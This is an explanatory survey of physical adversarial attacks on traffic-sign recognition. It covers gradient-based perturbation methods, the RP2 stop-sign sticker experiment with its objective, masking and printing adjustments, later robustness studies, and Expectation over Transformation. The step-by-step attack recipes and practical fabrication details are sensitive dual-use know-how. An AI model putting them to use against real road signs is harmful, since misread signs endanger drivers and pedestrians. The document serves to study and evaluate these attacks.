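# Physical adversarial attacks on traffic-sign recognition and their limits

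## How a sign classifier reads an image and what an attacker can see of it

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is the function in a car that detects road signs by camera and shows them to the driver or acts on them. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence of TSR at 13 or more of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. A physical adversarial attack on TSR deliberately changes what the camera films, for example with stickers on a stop sign, a printed poster over it or light projected onto it. People can still read the sign, but the software gives a wrong output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example and the alteration a perturbation. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the modern method of computing such perturbations to 2013, when two groups found it independently.

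Published success rates for these attacks range from a few per cent to 100%. To interpret any one of them, a reader has to know what kind of model the researchers attacked and how much of its inner workings they could see.

### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. A sign cropped to 32 by 32 pixels is therefore 3,072 numbers. A neural network passes these through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

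The last layer produces one raw score per class: one for "stop", one for "yield", and so on. These scores are the logits. They have no unit and no fixed range, so a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities. For logits z₁ to zₘ, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ))

A toy classifier with three classes might give a photograph the logits 6 for "stop", 3 for "speed limit 45" and 1 for "yield". Their exponentials are about 403.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 426.2. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, here "stop".

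Only the gaps between logits matter in this formula. Logits of 106, 103 and 101 would give the same three probabilities, and an attacker who wants "speed limit 45" would still have to close a gap of 3. The label alone doesn't show how large that gap is. Logits of 3.1, 3 and 1 also give "stop", though a tiny change in them would change the label. Because the probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes the network was built with, a plain classifier can't answer "none of these" and will name a road sign even when shown a picture of a cat.

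### Following the gradient

During training, a loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss for "stop" is about 0.055. The training algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

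An attacker can run the same calculation with the weights held fixed and the pixels free to move. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels: 3,072 numbers, each of which gives the direction and the steepness of the loss for one pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

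x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, J the loss, and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction of the slope, up or down, and discards its steepness.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a faint change can have a large effect because many small pushes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, with weights of average size 0.05. Moving every value by 0.02, about five steps out of 255, in the direction that helps the attacker shifts the score by 0.02 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 3.07. That is enough to close the gap in the toy example. Random noise of the same strength has much less effect because its pushes mostly cancel. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the common designs behave enough like them for the method to work. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits,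 a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. The perturbation there was a quarter of the full brightness range, so it was visible, but people can still read such digits easily.

The recipe as written is an untargeted attack: it pushes the image away from the true label and accepts whatever wrong label comes up. For a targeted attack, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the mirror image:

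x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, t))

Now t is the label the attacker wants, and each step is chosen to reduce the loss. In the toy example, the loss for "speed limit 45" starts at about 3.055, and the attacker tries to bring it close to zero. Taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time usually works better than taking one large step, at least while the image remains digital.

### What the attacker can see

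All of this assumes that the attacker has the classifier's weights. Attackers often have much less information, and each missing piece changes what they can do.

| What the attacker sees | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Weights, and so gradients (white-box access) | Compute the exact gradient and refine the perturbation offline until it works. |
| Raw logits | Send in altered images, measure how far each class score moves, and estimate the gradient from the differences. |
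| Full probabilities | Make the same estimate, provided the probabilities carry enough decimals to show small movements. |
| Top label only (hard-label access) | Find out on which side of a boundary each trial image falls, and feel a way along that boundary. |
| Nothing, with no queries at all | Compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it carries over to the target (a transfer attack). |

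Every row below the first is a form of black-box access. NIST groups logits and probabilities together as "score-based" and adds a gray-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Separating logits from probabilities is useful because rounded probabilities can hide an attacker's progress. If the logit for "stop" leads by 13, the runner-up has a probability of about two in a million. An interface that prints three decimals shows this as 0.000 and keeps doing so while the attacker narrows the gap, whereas the logits would show every step.

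In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how many more queries an attacker needs when a classifier reveals less of its output. They ran targeted attacks on Inception v3, a classifier of everyday objects. Their attack needed a median of 11,550 queries when it could see the probabilities, 49,624 when it could see only the top class and its probability, and about 2.7 million when it could see only the label. The share of images on which it succeeded fell only from 99.2% to 90%, so the main effect of having less information was to increase the number of queries. Methods have since improved, and NIST says recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Even that is a lot if each query requires printing a sign, mounting it and driving past.

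Researchers disagree about which row of the table describes a real car. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that real applications rarely expose scores or logits, so the attacks that matter for systems such as autonomous cars are those that use only the label. Wang and colleagues choose the bottom row. They write that commercial TSR software is closed and nobody has an effective general way to reverse-engineer it, so the transfer attack is the realistic one. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, justified white-box access partly because an attacker could extract a close copy of a vehicle's model, and partly because defenders should study the strongest attacker. The second reason holds even if the first does not, but it makes a white-box success rate closer to an upper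 limit than to a prediction of what a real attacker would achieve.

### Classifiers, detectors and kinds of wrong output

A classifier gives one label to an image already cropped to a single object. A car's camera captures whole street scenes, so the car needs a detector, which finds the objects in a scene, draws a box round each and labels it. According to Wang and colleagues, traffic-sign recognition systems increasingly rely on neural-network detectors.

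*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how the detector YOLO v2 works. YOLO v2 divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. Each box has a position, a confidence that it contains an object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The software multiplies the confidence by the highest class probability, discards every box whose product is below a threshold, and then removes near-duplicates. Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then label them.

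A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier. A classifier can only misclassify a sign, which means giving it the wrong label. A detector can also miss a real sign, which is the aim of a hiding attack, or report a sign that is not there, which is the aim of an appearing attack. To hide a stop sign, the attacker must push the "stop" score below the threshold in every box that might detect it. This is easier in one respect, because no other class has to outscore "stop", but the attack fails if even one box stays above the threshold.

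The sign also moves across the grid as the car moves, so different cells, with different weights, process it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) adds that a detector has to find the sign's bounding box itself and cannot place it very accurately. A pattern tuned to one neat crop will therefore appear in many slightly shifted ones. A high success rate against a classifier does not by itself show that an attack will work on a detector.

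### Two collections of sign pictures

Most of the sign classifiers in these experiments were trained on one of two public datasets. The American one, the *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, covers 47 types of US sign, with 7,855 labelled signs on 6,610 video frames, some of them in grayscale. The signs range from 6 by 6 to 167 by 168 pixels. Some types appear far more often than others, so Eykholt and colleagues kept only the 17 most common for the classifier they attacked.

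The German dataset is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Its documentation, *GTSRB dataset*, lists more than 50,000 images in 43 classes. Each image shows a single sign with a narrow border and measures from 15 by 15 to 250 by 250 pixels. The training images come in groups of 30 that show the same physical sign. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* reports a 2011 competition, held before anyone had proposed sticker attacks, in which a committee of neural networks labelled 99.46% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 98.84% for people.

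GTSRB is purely a classification dataset because its images are already cropped around the signs. A related dataset, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, has 900 full scenes, each containing zero to six signs. Attack research has nonetheless mostly used the cropped images, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) still names GTSRB and LISA as datasets on which researchers test attacks first tried on general photographs. Researchers sometimes combine the two datasets. Eykholt and colleagues had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they replaced the stop signs in GTSRB with American ones from LISA.

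### From the screen to the printed page

Until 2016, work on adversarial examples for neural networks assumed that the attacker could feed a file directly into the model. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested what happens when the image reaches the model through a camera instead. The researchers used white-box access to Inception v3 to alter ordinary photographs to fool it. They printed the altered photographs next to the originals on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a Nexus 5x phone, cropped the pictures out automatically and ran the classifier again. Each experiment used 102 images.

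They compared three ways of computing the perturbation. The "fast" method is the one-step recipe above. The "basic iterative" method repeats it in small steps. The "least-likely class" method is a targeted attack that moves the image in small steps toward the label the network rated least likely. The figures below are for randomly chosen images, with each pixel value changed by at most 16 out of 255, and are based only on the network's top label.

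| Method | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |

The destruction rate is the share of successful digital attacks that fail after the image is printed and photographed. Printing and photographing reversed the methods' digital ranking. The iterative least-likely class method almost always worked on digital files but rarely on photographed prints, while the simpler fast method lost little of its effectiveness. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer perturbations of iterative methods, which depend on exact pixel values that printing and photography do not preserve. In separate simulations, changes in brightness and contrast undid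 few of the attacks, whereas blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90% of the iterative ones.

About two thirds of the fast method's photographs were misclassified, but so were a fifth of the clean ones, so the perturbation accounts for roughly 43 percentage points. Kurakin's team also took the photographs under easy conditions, by hand in normal indoor light, with the camera pointed more or less straight at the page. Eykholt and colleagues later wrote that the experiment did not vary the angle or distance. That is slightly overstated, since a hand-held phone moves a little, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also judges that the prints seem to work only within a narrow range of views. Kurakin's team also showed some of the prints to a phone app that ran a different model, and its labels changed. This demonstrated a transfer attack in the physical world,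 but the team reported no success rate.

They had not tried to allow for the printer or the camera, so they described their figures as a lower bound. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) later repeated the experiment with results that support this description. It used an iPhone 13 Pro and computed the loss from the classifier's output on the photographed print. In many cases the classifier's accuracy on the photographs fell to zero, with pixel changes of at most 16 out of 255. The same perturbations worked poorly when the classifier was given the digital files directly. Printing was the main obstacle, more so than photography.

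### What a pattern on a real sign has to survive

A sheet of paper on a desk is still a long way from a sign at a junction. *The Outline of Deception* divides a physical attack into four steps: compute the perturbation, manufacture it, let the camera capture it, and only then attack the model. A digital attack skips the two in the middle, and that is where most of the trouble lies. Eykholt and colleagues set out what can go wrong there:

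- The distance and angle between camera and sign change all the time as a car approaches. On a sign that is only six pixels wide, like the smallest in LISA, a sticker a tenth of the sign's width covers less than one pixel.
- Light and weather vary, and there may be dirt on the sign or on the lens.
- The attacker has no control over the background. Digital methods spread the perturbation over the whole image, sky and trees included, but on the street only the surface of the sign is available, and what lies behind it shifts with the viewpoint.
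- A camera has to be able to register the pattern at all, which limits how faint it can be.
- Printers cannot produce every colour, and they reproduce the rest with some error.

A sticker on a stop sign also can't be adjusted once it is up, so the same pattern has to work in frame after frame, from far away and close up. Kurakin's team computed a new perturbation for every picture, whereas Eykholt's group designed their sticker algorithm to find a single pattern that works across all those views.

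## The stop-sign sticker experiment of 2017 and 2018

Eykholt's group stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign, and a classifier they had trained classified it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues first described the experiment in July 2017, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. The group presented a revised version of the paper at a computer-vision conference in 2018, with Eykholt as first author, a new title and extra tests on household objects. Both versions use the same algorithm, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2).

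RP2 minimizes an objective, a formula that gives each candidate pattern a score, with lower scores for better attacks. The simplest form of the objective covers one photograph, and each added term accounts for something that happens to a sign on a street.

### The objective for one photograph

Take one cropped photograph x of a stop sign. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a change to each of its 3,072 pixel values, such that the classifier f gives the altered image x + δ a chosen wrong label y*. The attacker would also like the change to be small. RP2 puts both aims into one sum:

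minimize over δ:  λ‖δ‖ₚ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

J is the cross-entropy loss, measured here against the target label, so it falls as the classifier gives "speed limit 45" a higher probability. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the total size of the change, and the constant λ sets how heavily that size counts. A larger λ gives a fainter pattern and usually a less certain misreading.

Unlike the fast gradient sign method, this formula puts no tight limit on the change to any one pixel. A few pixels can change from red to black if that lowers the loss enough, which makes stickers possible. The software finds δ by computing the gradient through the classifier's weights and taking many small steps that reduce the loss, so the attacker needs white-box access.

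### Many views at once

Evtimov, in *Physical Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, a set of lecture slides, points out that a pattern found this way is valid only for a single viewpoint. RP2 therefore replaces the loss on one photograph with the average loss over many:

minimize over δ:  λ‖δ‖ₚ + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + δ), y*)

Suppose pattern A gives "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead but only 0.02 from an angle of 45 degrees, while pattern B gives it 0.6 from both. A's losses are about 0.01 and 3.91, which average 1.96. B's loss is 0.51 in both views. RP2 would select B because its average loss is lower. B is less effective from straight ahead, but it makes "speed limit 45" the most probable label in both views. A pattern with a low average loss can still fail in some views, as RP2's patterns did.

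The views xᵢ are photographs of the sign and synthetic variants of those photographs. For the poster attacks, the team used 34 high-resolution photographs, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. None of them came from the classifiers' training data. The software makes the variants by randomly cropping, brightening or distorting the photographs.

Athalye and colleagues developed the same idea at about the same time under the name Expectation over Transformation, and demonstrated it with a 3D-printed turtle. They simulated the changes of view, whereas RP2 also uses real photographs, which record things a simulation may leave out, such as glare or the camera's processing. But the photographs show a clean sign, and the software adds the pattern digitally, so they don't show how a real sticker reflects light or how printing changes its colours.

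### Keeping the pattern on the sign

A mask M keeps the pattern off the background. It is a grid with the value 1 wherever the attacker may change the sign and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying δ by M, pixel by pixel, removes every change outside the permitted area. That area is the whole octagon for a poster, but only the patches where the stickers will go for a sticker attack.

The sign's position, rotation and size also vary between photographs. An alignment function Tᵢ therefore shifts, rotates and resizes the single pattern to match the sign in photograph i. The pattern then moves with the sign, as a sticker would, instead of staying at the same pixels in every image. This lets every photograph contribute to the same design.

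With the mask, the alignment function and a term for printing, the full objective is:

minimize over δ:  λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + average over i of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

### The non-printability score

NPS stands for non-printability score. It penalizes colours that a printer can't reproduce. Given a palette P of printable colours, the software takes each colour p̂ in the pattern, multiplies together its distances from all the colours in the palette, and adds up the products:

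NPS = Σ over p̂ in the pattern of ( Π over p′ in P of |p̂ − p′| )

If a colour matches any entry in the palette, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero. With a palette of three greys of brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 scores 0, a pixel of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, and a pure white pixel of 1.0 scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. The score favours colours that the printer can produce but doesn't restrict the pattern to them.

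Sharif and colleagues devised the score for printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) criticizes this line of work, including RP2, for relying on a fixed reference palette instead of measuring the printer in use. The road-sign team ran into a problem of this kind with white and solved it by hand.

### Finding where to put the stickers

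The team wanted the stickers to look like ordinary vandalism, which drivers are used to seeing on signs. They first shaped the mask like graffiti, with the words "LOVE" and "HATE" on either side of "STOP". This mask worked less well than a poster covering the whole sign. They suspected that the letters covered parts of the sign that had little effect on the classifier, so they used RP2 to find the parts that mattered.

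The method depends on the choice of norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. The L2 norm squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. Suppose each unit of change to pixel A lowers the loss by 0.03, and each unit of change to pixel B lowers it by 0.01. If the L1 norm is limited to 10, it is best to change only A, which lowers the loss by 0.30. If the L2 norm is limited to 10, it is best to change A by 9.49 and B by 3.16, which lowers the loss by about 0.316. An L2 limit therefore spreads the change over every pixel that helps at all, while an L1 limit concentrates it where each unit has the most effect.

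RP2 makes use of this in two passes:

1. Run the optimization with L1 and a mask that covers the whole octagon. The surviving changes gather in a few small regions.
2. Look at the result, draw rectangles over those regions, and run the optimization again with L2 and only the rectangles as the mask.

A person chooses the rectangles by eye. Evtimov and colleagues chose that shape because it would look like abstract art, and call the result a camouflage art attack. On LISA-CNN, the first of their two classifiers, the optimizer filled the rectangles with solid black and solid white. The team explains that a small area has to change a lot to have the same effect as a faint change over the whole sign.

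### Making the posters and stickers

The stop sign was 30 inches (76 cm) across. For a poster, the team printed a full-size sign with the pattern on it, cut it to shape and laid it over the real one. For stickers, they printed the whole sign, cut out the patches and used the rest of the print as a stencil to position them.

The camera didn't register white patches on ordinary paper as full white, partly because cameras adjust their own white balance. The team switched to photo paper for the white patches, since it reflects more light, and kept plain paper for the black ones. Shrinking the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels also blended the edges of a sticker into the red around it in pictures taken from far away or from the side, so the team made all the stickers larger than the computed pattern.

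The researchers acknowledge that these adjustments led to the success rates they report. Those rates therefore reflect both RP2 and the work of people who could try a sticker, look at the result and try again.

### Two classifiers, the laboratory and the car park

The team attacked two classifiers. LISA-CNN is a small network with three convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) followed by one fully connected layer. The team trained it on 4,597 American signs in 17 classes, and it labelled 91% of the test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN is a larger network trained on the German dataset, with American stop signs swapped in. It labelled 95.7% of its test set correctly, and 99.4% of 181 stop-sign photographs the team had taken.

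There was no standard way to test a physical attack, so the team designed one with two stages. In the laboratory stage, they photographed each sign from 15 fixed positions:

- at 5 feet, from 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees;
- at 10 feet, from 0, 15 and 30 degrees;
- at 15 and 20 feet, from 0 and 15 degrees;
- at 25, 30 and 40 feet, from straight ahead only.

For the drive-by stage, the researchers mounted a smartphone on a car and started recording about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign. They drove toward it on a straight track at up to 20 mph (32 km/h) and stopped recording once they had passed it. They then took every tenth frame, cropped it to the sign and ran the classifier on it. Taking every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference. The test took place in a mostly empty car park, and a team member held the sign in place.

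The success rate compares each altered sign with a clean one photographed from the same distance d and angle g:

success rate = (number of views where f(clean) = y and f(altered) = y*) ÷ (number of views where f(clean) = y)

A view counts only if the classifier identifies the clean sign correctly, so ordinary mistakes can't inflate the result the way they could with Kurakin's printed photographs. LISA-CNN identified every clean sign correctly in the stop-sign tests.

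### What the team measured

All the rates in this table are for targeted attacks.

| Attack | Classifier | Target label | Laboratory images | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 (66.67%) | no figure |
| Art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 84.8% |
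| Art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 (80%) | 87.5% |
| Poster over a Right Turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 (73.33%) | no figure |

With only fifteen images, each one accounts for 6.67 percentage points of the success rate, and an attack that worked in 82% of randomly chosen views would still score 15 out of 15 about one time in twenty. The two 100% laboratory figures show that the attack worked at every position the team tried, but it could still fail at others.

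The team's image-by-image results say more than the totals. Grouped by distance, the sticker results are as follows.

| Distance | Graffiti on LISA-CNN | Art on LISA-CNN: average confidence in "speed limit 45" | Art on GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet | 1 of 5 | 0.47 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 feet | 2 of 3 | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |
| 15 feet | 2 of 2 | 0.79 | 1 of 2 |
| 20 feet | 2 of 2 | 0.68 | 2 of 2 |
| 25 to 40 feet | 3 of 3 | 0.70 | 3 of 3 |

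The graffiti column shows 10 successes out of 15, which matches the published rate of 66.67%. Four of the five failures were at 5 feet, and the other was at 10 feet and an angle of 30 degrees. LISA-CNN classified the sign as "stop" in four of the failures and as "yield" in the fifth. Angle alone can't explain the failures, because the attack also failed at 5 feet from straight ahead.

A car at 20 mph covers 10 feet in about a third of a second, so a correct reading at that range comes too late for the car to brake. The graffiti worked every time at 15 feet and beyond. The headline figure therefore understates how well the attack worked at the distances where a driver or a car would need to read the sign, though that judgement rests on only seven images.

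The art stickers show a milder version of the same pattern. They fooled the classifier in all 15 images, but only narrowly at 5 feet. From that distance at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31, while its average confidence on clean stop signs was 96.8%. In the drive-by test, the art stickers failed only in frames taken less than about 5 feet from the sign. Evtimov and colleagues saw the same thing with GTSRB-CNN. They note that they had designed the pattern for longer distances and that an attacker could include closer photographs in the optimization.

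The three laboratory failures of the attack on GTSRB-CNN had to do with viewing angle. From 15 feet straight ahead, the network classified the sign as "speed limit 80" with 0.98 confidence. From the same distance but 15 degrees to the side, it correctly classified the sign as "stop" with 0.90 confidence. The drive-by track was straight, which may be why this attack did slightly better from the car than in the laboratory.

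The attack's effect on a car depends on how the car combines results from different frames. The team expected a vehicle to classify every few frames and take a majority vote. If 84.8% of the frames are classified as "speed limit 45", a vote over the whole approach gives the wrong sign. A system that gave more weight to frames taken closest to the sign would do better, but it would recognize the stop sign later.

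On the Right Turn sign, the team allowed changes only to the arrow and raised λ to keep them faint. LISA-CNN classified the sign as "stop" in 11 of 15 images, "added lane" in three and "yield" in one, so the attack succeeded every time as an untargeted attack. The confidence of the top label was low, though, between 0.13 and 0.52. The training data contained only 92 Right Turn signs, fewer than for any other class, so the network may not have learned to recognize that sign well.

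The 2018 version also reports tests of stickers on household objects, with Inception v3 as the classifier. Inception v3 classified a microwave as a phone in 9 of 10 images (90%) and a coffee mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14 (71.4%), and it mislabeled the mug in the other four images too. The method is therefore not limited to road signs or small classifiers, but the distances in these tests were much shorter, up to 20 feet for the microwave and 32 inches for the mug.

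### Hand-made crops, uncontrolled light and an open question about people

The team had the weights of both classifiers. They did not establish whether the attack would work without the weights, or whether a pattern computed on one classifier would fool another.

The researchers also cropped the sign out of each test image by hand, to match the images they had given to RP2. In a car, a detector would have to find the sign first, and critics soon made this their main objection. The team later repeated the test of the art stickers with pseudo-random crops that always contained at least most of the sign.

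| Classifier | Targeted success, hand-made crops | Targeted success, pseudo-random crops | Any wrong label, pseudo-random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 60% | 100% |

Loose crops reduced targeted success by 20 to 30 percentage points but rarely restored the correct label. GTSRB-CNN classified the sign correctly in 2 of the 15 hand-cropped images and in none of the randomly cropped ones. The attacker mostly lost control over which wrong label came out. That would matter to an attacker who wants the sign classified as a speed limit, but not to one who only wants the stop sign misclassified.

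The team also didn't control the lighting. Their photographs range from indoor light to daylight, so the patterns survived some variation, but the team can't say how much the attack depends on lighting. They left partial occlusion of the sign for later study.

Evtimov and colleagues made the stickers resemble graffiti or abstract art so that passers-by would take them for vandalism. They thought it reasonable to assume people would, since many city signs have something stuck or sprayed on them, but they ran no user study to test this. In his lecture slides, Evtimov still lists it as an open question, along with whether deployed systems are vulnerable at all.

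### How much of the result belongs to LISA-CNN

LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN became the standard targets for later attacks on sign classifiers. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) tested whether these two models are unusually easy to attack. They trained both designs, and a third with a spatial transformer (a component that learns to straighten its input), on both datasets. For each of the six resulting models, they computed two new stop-sign patterns, one meant to look like dirt or graffiti and one allowed to be conspicuous. Their two-stage method was modelled on RP2 and used an L1 pass to find the mask.

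The researchers printed the altered signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera toward them from far away. The table shows how often each model gave the target label, first for the inconspicuous pattern and then for the visible one.

| Design | Trained on LISA | Trained on GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% / 100% | 1.71% / 39.14% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52.01% / 61.0% | 2.71% / 4.62% |
| With spatial transformer | 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% |

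LISA-CNN trained on its usual data was the only combination of network and training data that failed completely under both patterns. When the same network was trained on the German data, the inconspicuous pattern produced the target label in under 2% of cases. The training data therefore seem to matter at least as much as the network, and Pavlitska and colleagues suspect that the small size of the LISA dataset caused the failure. In digital tests, they also found that five general-purpose image classifiers were mostly harder to fool than the sign-specific networks. Two of the five, MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, largely resisted both kinds of pattern.

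The comparison with RP2 isn't exact. Pavlitska's team optimized their patterns using only synthetic changes of view, without real photographs, and some patterns came out almost invisible. The LISA-trained model with the spatial transformer gave the target label with over 88% confidence for both digital patterns, but never gave it in the printed tests. A more faithful version of RP2, with photographs and hand-enlarged stickers, might have done better. Even so, Eykholt's group reported their 100% success rate for the art stickers against what looks like the easiest target in the field.

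A classifier can still misread a sign when the targeted success rate is low, as Pavlitska and colleagues point out. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, still use RP2 as one of their three test attacks, and they count every wrong label. They computed the patterns on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, then tested four newer classifiers on the altered images, which makes this a transfer attack. On the German signs, the four classifiers were right on 96 to 99% of clean images but only 50 to 67% of altered ones. They also trained the same four designs with written descriptions of the signs as an extra guide, which raised accuracy on the altered German signs by about 2 to 5 percentage points.

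## Whether distance, angle and object detectors defeat the attack

In July 2017, the same month Evtimov's group published the sticker experiment, four researchers at the University of Illinois argued that such attacks would matter little to a moving car. A car sees a sign from many distances and angles, and they expected a perturbation that works from one viewpoint to fail from most others. In October they added that cars use object detectors, and that nobody had yet fooled one with a physical sign. By the end of 2018 several groups, including the Illinois group, had fooled detectors this way outdoors.

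### The claim that distance destroys the effect

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car. They used 100 to compute perturbations on YOLO, pretrained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs, and another 30 to compute perturbations on their own sign classifier. They tried the one-step fast method, its iterative version, and L-BFGS, an optimizer that searches for a small change with the desired effect. Then they printed the cropped signs on A4 paper, photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran YOLO on the photographs. Because the sheets were much smaller than real signs, these distances simulated viewing a real sign from a few metres away.

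| Perturbation computed on | Method | Signs detected at 0.5 m | Signs detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO | None (clean sign) | 65% | 28% |
| YOLO | Fast | 57% | 29% |
| YOLO | Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| YOLO | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |
| Classifier | None (clean sign) | 67% | 30% |
| Classifier | Fast | 47% | 7% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% |

The iterative attack on YOLO fits the claim best. It cut the detection rate from 65% to 29% at half a metre and had no effect at 1.5 metres. But YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few detections to prevent.

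The fast attack computed on the classifier contradicts the claim. At 0.5 metres YOLO detected the altered signs 70% as often as the clean ones, and at 1.5 metres only 23% as often, so this attack got stronger with distance. The sample was only 30 signs, and the 1.5-metre figure compares two detections of altered signs with nine of clean ones. Lu and colleagues attribute the result to the classifier attack's coarser patterns, which a camera can still pick up from further away. It is also a transfer attack, from the classifier to YOLO. The table shows that an attack's strength depends on distance, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

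The attack on YOLO was also poorly designed. It pushed every number in the detector's output toward zero, including the box coordinates, when only the evidence for a stop sign mattered. The researchers conceded that this wasn't ideal. More importantly, none of the three methods was designed to find a pattern that works from more than one viewpoint.

The team also made larger prints, though still smaller than a real sign, fixed them to an actual stop sign and drove toward it with YOLO running at two frames per second. They report that YOLO rarely got the altered signs wrong, but give no rates. They describe one sign that it labelled as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the rest. They argued from this that a simple majority vote over recent frames would protect a car, because attacks get weaker with distance and the vote would therefore start with many correct detections as the sign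 came into range.

### The cat and the turtle

Ian Goodfellow told the news site Quartz that the perturbations in these tests "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Nicolas Papernot, who often worked with him, said a more sophisticated attacker would design the pattern for different angles. OpenAI published such an attack within five days.

Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, first confirmed part of the Illinois argument. He had altered a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 labelled it a desktop computer, and enlarging the picture by a factor of just 1.002 was enough to bring back the right label. His remedy was to include the changes of view in the optimization. Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write the objective as

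maximize over x′:  average over t of log P(y* | t(x′)),  with no pixel value changed by more than ε

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of scale, and y* is the label the attacker wants. At every step the software draws new transformations, computes a gradient for each and follows their average. This method, Expectation over Transformation, is the counterpart of RP2's average over photographs.

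One experiment compared three ways of making an adversarial picture of a cat work at every zoom level from 1 to 5. An ordinary attack worked only at a zoom of 1. An attack optimized for zooms of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 worked at those values but failed in between. An attack optimized for zooms drawn at random from the whole range worked throughout it.

A later version of the paper extends the method to solid objects. In simulation, the average success rate was 96.4% for 1,000 flat images and 83.4% for 200 three-dimensional models, with a view counted as a success only if it received the target label. The team then 3D-printed a turtle that Inception v3 was meant to classify as a rifle and a baseball it was meant to classify as an espresso, and photographed each 100 times.

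| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

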